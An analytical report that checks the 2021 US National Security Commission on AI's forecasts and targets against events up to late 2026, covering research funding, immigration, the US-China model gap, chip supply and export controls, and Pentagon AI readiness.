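# The 2021 National Security Commission on AI report: its forecasts scored against what happened

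## What the commission predicted and how to score it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US advisory body that Congress created in 2018, in that year's defense authorization act, to advise on how the country should develop AI for its security and defense. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, Congress and the executive branch nominated the fifteen members, who began work in the spring of 2019 and reached consensus across party lines. They approved the report on 1 March 2021. The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Their message to Congress and the President, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, contains the report's best-known line: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

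Several commissioners ran businesses that stood to gain from the advice. The members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to take over Amazon itself; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google Cloud. Horvitz and Moore abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's same-day article, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain U.S. dominance*. Chapter 2 dealt with the digital foundations of the US Department of Defense, and chapter 11 with federal research money and cloud computing for researchers. VentureBeat mentioned no abstention by Catz or Jassy, whose firms also sell cloud services.

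About a third of the commission's fifteen members were current or former bosses of big technology companies. The rest included a NASA laboratory scientist, a university president and a former communications regulator. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, rejected the idea that the commission was independent at all, but she overstated the industry's presence when she described the members as basically all such bosses. Still, people whose firms would sell the computing were warning that the government bought too little of it. This is a good reason to check their forecasts against events, though it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

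The report is 756 pages long, with sixteen chapters in two parts, one on defending the country and one on winning a technology competition with China. Most of it is advice, including drafts of laws and executive orders. It makes few forecasts, mainly in the opening pages as reasons to take the advice, and their wording changes from one page to the next.

### The claims

The clearest example is the forecast about China, which appears in four versions. In the introduction, the commission wrote that if the United States fails to act, it "will likely lose its leadership position" in AI to China within a decade. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission said China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". Schmidt and Work wrote only that they "take seriously China's ambition" to do so within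 a decade. The chapter "A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation" states that China "stands a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation.

The four wordings make different claims. The introduction predicts an outcome with odds above even, whereas a "reasonable chance" could mean one in five. The executive summary's sentence describes what China is capable of, so it could be true even if China never takes the lead, and the letter's describes what Beijing wants. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) quoted the executive summary's sentence, but its headline presented the capability as an outcome. The introduction's version is the one worth scoring because only it commits the commission to what will probably happen. All four wordings give China about ten years, so the forecast's deadline is around March 2031.

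The table sets out the main claims with their types and dates.

| Claim, with the commission's own words in quotation marks | Type | Due |
|---|---|---|
| If it does not act, the United States "will likely lose its leadership position" in AI to China | Conditional forecast | March 2031 |
| The armed forces' technical advantage "could be lost within the next decade" unless they adopt AI faster | Conditional forecast | March 2031 |
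| "By 2025, the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community must be AI-ready" | Target | End of 2025, on the generous reading |
| The US supply of advanced chips "is at risk without concerted government action" | Warning | No date |
| The United States should "stay at least two generations ahead of China" in chips | Target | Continuous |
| Federal AI research outside defense should reach "$32 billion per year by 2026" | Target | September 2026, the end of the fiscal year |
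| States, criminals and terrorists will "pair AI software with commercially available drones" | Forecast | No date |
| Well-tested autonomous weapons that a human authorizes can comply with "international humanitarian law" | Judgment | No date |
| A global ban on such weapons is "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States" | Judgment | No date |
| Washington should seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans can authorize nuclear use | Request | No date |

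### The scoring rules

A target is a goal with a date or a threshold, which the government either meets or misses. Readers can infer little about the commission's foresight from a miss. Schmidt and Work called for the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025 because they thought it was moving too slowly, so a miss would be consistent with that view.

A conditional forecast has the form "unless you do A, B will happen", and it can be tested only if nobody does A. If Washington had carried out the whole program and the United States still led in 2031, the forecast would count as untested, not as right or wrong. Warnings have a related problem, because a good one can prevent the danger it describes. If Congress reads that the country's chips come from a plant 110 miles from China and pays for plants at home, and the danger then shrinks, the warning may look wrong because it worked. But the same reasoning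 can excuse any failed warning, so a claim of prevention needs evidence that somebody acted and that the action changed the result.

Judgments, such as the claim that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, don't come true on a particular date, so one can only weigh later evidence for and against them.

The commission's forecasts can't be given a numerical accuracy score because it gave no probabilities. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If China does not take the lead, reading "likely" as 60% gives a score of 0.36, and reading it as 90% gives 0.81. Reading "a reasonable chance" as 20% gives 0.04. The score therefore depends on which passage the scorer uses and how they convert its wording into a probability.

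The verdicts are therefore in words. Each forecast or warning gets one of five: borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, not yet due, or cannot be scored. Targets are marked met or missed.

### Did the United States act?

The China forecast depends on whether the United States carried out the commission's recommendations. The commission described these as "interlocking and mutually reinforcing actions that must be taken together", so adopting only a few would not meet its own standard. Washington did a great deal on chip subsidies and export controls, but those belong with the question of who makes the chips. It either did not act on most of the other civilian recommendations or adopted much smaller versions of them.

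The funding request is the easiest to check. In *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), its detailed plan for research, NSCAI asked Congress to double federal spending on AI research outside defense every year, from a baseline of $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. (Five doublings turn 1 into 32, so the figures work only if the first doubling comes in fiscal 2022.) That path required $16 billion in fiscal 2025. The government spent roughly $3.3 billion, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Spending had about tripled in five years, which is fast growth for a research budget, but it was only a fifth of the request. Totals vary with the method of counting, because NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, reports projects mainly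 about AI separately from those where AI plays a secondary part. That choice is unlikely to account for a fivefold gap.

The government missed the target by a wide margin. Fiscal 2026 ended in September 2026, and nothing in that year's budget points to a tenfold increase. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* shows that Congress cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university AI research, by $310 million, or 3%, though it still gave the agency more than double what the President had requested. Scientific American reported in 2026 that lawmakers at a hearing asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up even though Congress had approved the money.

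The commission's funding target was probably never within reach. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out in 2021 that Congress had just passed its own AI research initiative, with spending goals of a little over $1 billion a year and modest increases after that. The commission was asking the same lawmakers for about thirty times as much. The direction has not changed since. Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the White House's fiscal 2027 proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers alongside a 10% cut to research outside defense.

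The commission also wanted a National Technology Foundation, a new agency alongside the NSF that would turn laboratory results into working technology, with a budget rising to $20 billion a year. Instead of creating it, Congress used the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to write a technology directorate into the existing NSF. The NSF's entire budget is now less than half of what the commission wanted for the new agency.

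The national AI research infrastructure did better, at least in part. Its core was a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers outside the big companies. The commission priced it at only $30 million a year to begin with, and Congress had already ordered a task force to plan it before the final report came out. The NSF opened a pilot in January 2024. The pilot is a real result, but it is small compared with the rest of the plan, which included a network of national test sites, large open data sets and thirty more university AI institutes. The NSF's core AI budget was not growing to match either. The NSF planned $342 million of AI spending in its computing directorate in fiscal 2024 and requested $285 million for fiscal 2026.

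Something similar happened to the Digital Service Academy. The commission called the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to military readiness for AI. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* proposed an accredited university, modeled on the five military academies, to train civilians for every federal department. Congress had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), study the idea, and GAO published *Digital Services* in November 2021. According to IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, GAO endorsed the concept but warned that slow hiring and low pay could make it hard to keep the graduates. In the defense act for fiscal 2023, Congress authorized a scholarship program instead. Students at existing universities get up to five years of funding and owe the Pentagon a year of civilian work for each year funded. Sponsors hoped for as many as 500 graduates a year. The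 program may well be more sensible than building a university from scratch, but it serves only the Pentagon, while the commission wanted to serve every federal department.

NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021) includes the text of an amendment that would raise the cap on employment-based green cards, which grant permanent residence, from 140,000 to 280,000. The commission also asked for green cards for foreign students who earn science and engineering doctorates at American universities, and for new visas for entrepreneurs and for specialists in emerging technology. More than four years later the cap was still 140,000. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, found that the law on permanent residence had barely changed since 1990, that most employment-based green cards went to workers' spouses and children, and that the backlog had passed one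 million. Requests that needed no new law fared better. The Biden administration revived a dormant rule for foreign entrepreneurs in 2021 and loosened its guidance on visas for people of extraordinary ability in 2022.

Finally, the commission wanted someone in charge of technology policy. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) includes a draft executive order for a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the Vice President, with its own staff, a yearly national technology strategy and a say over agency budgets. A President could have signed it without Congress. Eighteen months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, complained in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* that the country "still has no process or person responsible for achieving technology advantage". President Biden set up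 a White House AI council in October 2023, under a deputy chief of staff, but its job was to coordinate a single executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The condition "if the United States does not act" largely held for research money, immigration law and White House organization, but not for chips. The commission's other condition, "if current trends do not change", did not hold. Trends changed even though the government did little of what the commission asked, and the largest change came from companies. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024 by CSIS's figures, more than thirty times the federal research budget for AI outside defense.

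This makes the forecast easier to test. If the United States still leads in 2031, the commission cannot say it is because Congress took its advice on research and talent. It would have to credit the chip measures or concede that private money kept the country ahead. CSIS analysts would dispute the second explanation, because they argue that companies build on early ideas from public research, so private money cannot replace it. If they are right, some of the harm from the missing billions would appear only after the forecast period ends.

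## Whether China took the lead in AI, and who makes the chips

China had not taken the lead in AI by December 2026. In every broad comparison from that year, the best American model was ahead of the best Chinese one. Estimates of the lead range from about two months to about eight, depending heavily on who measures it and how. The lead is much smaller than it was in 2023, and the forecast's deadline has not yet passed.

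### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The longest-running comparison comes from Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares countries using ratings based on these votes, which work like chess ratings. In May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). By February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind the top American model. In March 2026 the gap was 39 points.

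Stanford HAI gives that gap as 2.7%, which the press repeated widely. The percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. Under the standard chess formula, a model d points ahead should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. A 39-point lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons, and a 300-point lead like the one in 2023 means winning about 85%. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can adapt their models to the site, so a high rating may partly reflect that adaptation.

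The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a bigger gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI scaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about twelve times as high.

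The gap behind that average varies widely by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. It scored 32% against 71% on difficult hacking challenges, and 44% against 78% on a private software test. The results DeepSeek published, on benchmarks it chose itself, implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private. However, CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and its average gives hacking as much weight as all of mathematics.

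Stronger Chinese models followed within months. In July, *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked the model of that name, from the Beijing company Moonshot, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a private set of office tasks. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index, as *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported, but it did not pass the best American model.

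The most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), takes the score of the best open-weight model and counts the days since a closed American model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows every day until the next release. Published estimates therefore differ partly because they were made at different points in the release cycle. Raschka's comparison covers only released models, and American labs may have reached these scores earlier in private.

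The trend in the American lead matters more for a forecast about 2031 than any single measurement. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, the think tank Schmidt founded, tracks that lead using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts it at 5. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Almost all of the catching up happened before February 2025, so extending that early trend in a straight line would have put China ahead long ago.

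| 2026 | What it measures | Best US model | Best Chinese model tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Visitors' votes on Arena (Stanford HAI) | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview: 1,464 | 39 points |
| April | Tests in five technical fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.5: 1,260 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 800 | About 8 months |
| July | Private office tasks (Artificial Analysis) | Claude Fable 5: 1,574 | Kimi K3: 1,543 | 31 points |
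| By October | More than 50 benchmarks combined (SCSP) | Claude Fable 5: 163 | Kimi K3: 158 | 5 points |
| December | Progress over time, released models (Raschka) | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 | 93 days |

Sources disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones in hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government test in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. By November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity. Its main evidence was a finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model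 that its developer had held back as too dangerous five months earlier. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter than six, so this is weak evidence that the lead has shrunk. The committees' warning about the danger is better supported, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

### Fields where China is ahead

China clearly leads in open-weight models. In Raschka's comparison, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models and about three months behind Kimi. The House committees found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leaders. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.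 Chinese models are not always cheaper, as Kimi K3's running costs show, but CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

China also files the most AI patents (69.7% of the world total) and publishes the most AI papers (23.2%), according to AI Index figures in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The filing count overstates China's influence, because American patents still draw more than half of all citations from later patents, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. China also leads in robots, with 54% of the world's new industrial installations in 2024.

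These leads are weak evidence for the commission's forecast, because some of them predate it. China had been the largest buyer of industrial robots since 2013, and Schmidt and Work's letter described China as already "an AI leader in some applications". The commission said America would lose its overall leadership, and the natural test of that is who has the best models. If leadership instead means supplying the models that most of the world builds on, one could reasonably say that China is taking it now.

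### How much of the progress came from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a standard technique and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

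An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The largest public numbers come from Anthropic, which accuses four Chinese firms of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to hold at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. SCSP, which collected these allegations, cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

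The details support that caution. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba, all between April and June 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek-R1 had nearly closed the gap. It attributes only 3.4 million to Moonshot, which has the best Chinese model, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If copying were the main cause, the labs that copied most would probably be ahead. But these figures are minimums from one American company, and they exclude whatever Chinese labs took from OpenAI.

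The answer affects the forecast because a lab that learns mainly from a leader's outputs can follow closely but will struggle to pass it. The Shanghai researchers raised this worry about relying too much on distillation. If Washington is right, the small gap exaggerates China's chance of taking the lead by 2031, but if the Chinese developers are right, their method does not hold them back.

Schmidt's later estimates put the United States ahead. In a talk that ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) dated to May 2026, he said the US lead was less than six months and that a year earlier he had thought it was one to two years. In October he again said about six months and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He added that China was not an enemy and that the competition was not zero-sum. Six months is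 within the measured range. His earlier estimate of one to two years was too high for the spring of 2025, if ITHome has the date right, because DeepSeek-R1 had already been released.

### Where the American lead came from

The commission foresaw that AI would take hundreds of billions of dollars, but it expected the federal government to spend them, and private investors did instead. Schmidt and Work called their $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" on the federal spending they expected. The Next Web puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, about seven times that $40 billion and 23 times the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion. The comparison with China is rough because the American figure leaves out most of what Google and Microsoft spend on data centers from their own revenue, and Chinese state funds make some of the investments that private investors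 make in America.

Schmidt and Work were more accurate in another part of the letter, where they worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. In March 2026 four American companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) held the top of Arena, within 25 points of each other. DeepSeek and Moonshot are partial exceptions, since neither is a giant and both came within months of the frontier. But richer labs had gone first, and the House committees say that state funds and subsidized computing help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

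### Dependence on Taiwan

All this spending depends on chips made mostly in Taiwan. In chapter 13 of its report, the commission estimated that East Asia would soon account for roughly 90% of leading-edge chip production. Schmidt and Work wrote that the "vast majority" came from "a single plant" across 110 miles of water from China. The manufacturer was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by Nvidia, Apple and others. The warning was accurate at the time. A 2021 industry estimate put 92% of the world's capacity for processors below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the rest in South Korea.

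The federal government subsidized chipmaking on about the scale the commission had asked for. NSCAI wanted perhaps $35 billion in federal investment and incentives, plus a 40% tax credit for chip plants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants, a 25% credit and $13 billion for research (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% for plants that open after 2025. A month later the Trump administration turned Intel's remaining grants into a government stake of about 10% in the company. Oxman (2026), in testimony to a House committee, put China's planned investment at $142 billion, $67 billion more than total American support under the act.

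The commission can claim only part of the credit. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, and Congress authorized the grant program in January 2021, two months before the final report. The report may have helped get the program funded. The biggest single expansion came in March 2025, when TSMC promised to bring its Arizona investment to $165 billion while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips.

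US plants now make some advanced chips, but progress is incomplete. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in volume in Arizona since late 2024. By then it had been making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan for two years, and it began volume production of 2-nanometre chips there at the end of 2025. Intel started high-volume production in Arizona in 2025 on 18A, a process it markets as a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, but its yields (the share of chips that work) were at first too low for normal profits. Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, was still not producing in volume at the end of 2025, and the company was aiming for 2026.

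The commission wanted several American sources of leading-edge chips. If only the newest process counts, there is one, Intel, which still makes mostly its own products. TSMC's Arizona plant also counts if a process one or two generations old is good enough, as it is for many AI chips. But at the end of 2025, TSMC still had to send Arizona-made wafers for Nvidia's best AI chips to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2025 that the finished Arizona site would have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below, so most of that capacity would still be in Taiwan.

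The commission's warning has proved partly right. It correctly described U.S. dependence on chips made in Taiwan, and that dependence has persisted through five years of concerted government action, although plants in Arizona have begun to reduce it. Nobody has blockaded Taiwan, so the disaster the commission warned about has not happened.

### Counting chip generations

Scoring the aim of staying "at least two generations ahead of China" requires a rule for counting generations, because names such as "5 nanometres" no longer describe any measurement on the chip. A simple rule is to count the steps in TSMC's sequence (16/12, 10, 7, 5, 3, 2) between the newest process in volume production anywhere and the newest in volume production at a Chinese company. Refinements of an existing process don't count.

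In 2021, by the figures in the commission's footnote, TSMC was at 5 nanometres and the best Chinese process was at 12. That is three steps: 10, 7 and 5. (Some engineers would leave out 10, which the industry passed through quickly, and count two.)

The late-2026 count depends on how one classifies the process that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC introduced after its 7-nanometre-class one. SMIC used the earlier process to make the 2023 Huawei chip mentioned in Oxman's testimony. In December 2025, engineers took apart a newer Huawei phone and found a chip made on the later process. The chip was denser than the 2023 one but clearly less dense than chips made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

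| | Leader | Best Chinese process | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 nm | 12 nm | 3 |
| Late 2026, if SMIC's newer process is an improved 7 nm | 2 nm | 7 nm | 3 |
| Late 2026, if it counts as 5 nm | 2 nm | 5 nm | 2 |

The target is met on either reading, but the second count is exactly the minimum, and another full step by SMIC during 2026 would lower both counts by one. The commission set the target for the United States, but the leader in the table is Taiwanese, and the only American process in the top class is Intel's 18A.

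Process names understate China's difficulty because they don't reflect yield or volume. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in one pass, so it has to print them in several passes on older equipment, which costs more and ruins more chips. In 2025, Nvidia was selling millions of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year.

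### What export controls did

The commission had asked for tighter limits on chipmaking machines, coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, the other main suppliers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted those machines and the most powerful AI chips, and the two allies added their own limits on machines in 2023. The controls probably held back Chinese chip manufacturing. SMIC still reached the 7-nanometre class with equipment it already had, but then advanced slowly while TSMC moved ahead by two generations. Some of the effect predates the 2022 rules, because the Dutch government had been withholding extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019.

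The effect on AI models is much harder to see. The American lead on Epoch AI's index shrank fastest between September 2023 and January 2025, while Washington was tightening the rules, and grew during 2025. The chip shortage may have started to hurt Chinese developers only later, since DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia chips that complied with the 2022 rules and were not banned until October 2023. But the lead may equally have grown in 2025 because of strong American releases unrelated to China's chip supply.

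The US government has also changed its export rules repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip weakened to comply with the rules, then allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. On 16 November 2026 the government announced new restrictions, according to AsiaOne. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and the campaign against distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. Schmidt, who says he worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, now thinks the policy has begun to fail because Chinese engineers have built top models on weaker hardware. The controls also make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a lab short of computing power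 can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then reuse it in training.

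## Whether the Pentagon was ready for AI by 2025

By the commission's definition, the Pentagon was not ready for AI at the end of 2025. It had just opened a commercial chatbot to its whole workforce, but it could not fully identify its AI specialists, and the services had not connected their data and command networks. Adoption sped up a great deal in 2026, after the deadline.

*AI and Warfare*, chapter 3 of NSCAI's final report, defines an AI-ready military as one whose members have "baseline digital literacy" and access to the infrastructure and software "required for ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations". An outsider can check four things: the troops' digital skills, the services' shared infrastructure and data, the software people have, and how widely forces use AI in exercises and operations. The most demanding requirement is that integration be "ubiquitous".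 A few good examples are not enough, because the Army had already used AI at several stages of targeting in a September 2020 exercise, before the commission finished its work.

The commission also set targets with dates or numbers. Some of the detail comes from NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021).

| Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance goals for AI and digital readiness | End of 2021 | Missed |
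| A joint warfighting network architecture | End of 2021 | Missed |
| Existing programs interoperable with a common digital system "wherever possible" (draft) | 2025 | Missed |
| At least 3.4% of the Pentagon's budget for science and technology (draft) | No date | Missed |
| $8 billion a year for AI research and development | 2025 | Missed on the Pentagon's own count |

Sources differ on when spending was supposed to reach $8 billion a year. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to the final report, lists that amount starting in fiscal 2022, but AIP reported that the commission wanted to reach it by 2025. This report's table uses the later date, which gives the Pentagon more time to meet the target.

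The two targets for 2021 were modest, since they required only plans. On 27 December 2021 President Biden signed a defense act in which Congress ordered the Pentagon to set performance objectives for its use of AI, which suggests the Pentagon had not yet set them. The Pentagon did approve a strategy that year for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its effort to connect every service's sensors and weapons. But GAO reported in January 2023 that officials had not yet settled which existing systems would be part of it. The Pentagon announced a first working version in February 2024. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment in the effort or measuring its progress.

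### Skills, data and shared systems

The commission wanted ordinary service members to know how to use data in decisions and work alongside automated systems. In the draft, it complained that most of them used their powerful computers only for slides, spreadsheets and email. There appears to be no public measure of these basic skills across the whole force, so the best available evidence is about specialists.

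The Pentagon had not finished identifying its AI workforce by the commission's 2025 deadline. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The Pentagon had written job descriptions for AI work but had not marked them in its personnel databases, and no office was responsible for finishing the task. As of September 2025, it had partly addressed one of GAO's three recommendations, and the other two were still open. It planned to finish marking the jobs by September 2026 and to complete the remaining steps by March 2027.

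The Pentagon's civilian workforce also shrank by 10.7%, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO figures reported by the news site DefenseScoop (2026). The figures don't show how many of those who left had technical skills, but a hiring freeze makes it harder to fix the shortage of technical staff that worried the commission. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years, and officials reported strained capacity.

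On infrastructure, the draft described a common digital system with a searchable catalog of data, shared tools for building AI, a marketplace of trained models and standard interfaces. Three years later, the Defense Business Board's *Creating A Digital Ecosystem* (2024) was still advising the Pentagon on how to build such a system. In March 2025, the think tank report *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) put data, interoperability and testing facilities at the top of its list of needed fixes. The National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) found "pockets of excellence" but no path to a unified capability, because the Air Force lacked a common architecture and steady funding. That study covered how the service designs and maintains equipment, which is broader than AI, but AI tools need the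 same shared data.

In 2022 the Pentagon made one structural change of the kind the commission wanted, merging several offices, including its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, into a Chief Digital and AI Office that answered to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 it moved the office down a level, under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Two of the GAO recommendations that the Pentagon had not finished carrying out were for that office. GAO had also found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, so each service had to work out for itself how to test a product or secure rights to the data.

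### What the Pentagon spent

Army Times put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at about $1.5 billion when the commission reported. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2025. On those figures, spending rose by about a fifth, to less than a quarter of the target.

The comparison is unreliable, though, because "AI" is not a fixed budget category. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2022 listed only $874 million for AI, little more than half the figure Army Times gave for about the same time. Much of the work is part of larger programs for aircraft, intelligence or logistics. An official can count the whole program, count only the software, or leave the program out, and public totals also omit classified projects. In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon gave autonomy its own budget heading and requested $13.4 billion. That was about seven times the AI figure from the year before, but most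 of the money was for drones and uncrewed boats, and only about $1.2 billion was for software that works across them.

The target of spending 3.4% of the budget on science and technology is easier to check because that category is older. The Pentagon requested $17.2 billion for it in fiscal 2025, about 2% of a total request of roughly $850 billion. Army Times put the share at about 3% in 2021, so unless the two figures count different things, the Pentagon moved away from the target.

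### Replicator as a test of speed

The commission's main complaint was that the Pentagon moved too slowly, and the Replicator program is the best test of that complaint from before the 2025 deadline. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They would operate in the air, on land and at sea, and be cheap enough to lose in combat. As late as December 2024 the deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the program, said it was on schedule, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*.

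The Pentagon was not ready for AI by 2025. The Congressional Research Service found that only hundreds of systems had arrived by August 2025, Responsible Statecraft reported. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hicks had promised "multiple thousands", or at least 2,000, and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, so the program delivered less than half of what she promised, and perhaps much less. Aviation Today (2025) quoted a Defense Innovation Unit official who accepted the lower number ("hundreds, not multiple 1,000s") but still considered the problem solved because the program had been a prototype effort.

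This defense has some merit. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract, and supporters say Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys equipment. Two years from announcement to delivery is quick for a department that often takes a decade. But Replicator promised systems in the field, and the commission's target concerned what forces could use by 2025.

The next program is much larger. Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, promised tens of thousands of small attack drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a first phase in which twelve companies build 30,000 drones by July 2026 at $5,000 each, a price that later falls to $2,300. Whether these drones contribute to AI readiness depends on their software, since a person can fly one by remote control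 without AI.

### The surge around the deadline

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, on 9 December 2025, three weeks before the deadline. Michael said that only 80,000 people had been using AI until then, because staff didn't know where to find it or what the rules allowed. Within about two months the site had 1.1 million users, according to DefenseScoop. Fortune reported that it had 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million, by the end of August 2026, when the Pentagon announced it was adding ChatGPT and Grok.

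GenAI.mil's user figures count everyone who has used the site, and most people seem to use it lightly. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by May, an average of 44 prompts each over five months, or about two a week. The total probably includes a small group of heavy users and a great many people who tried it once or twice.

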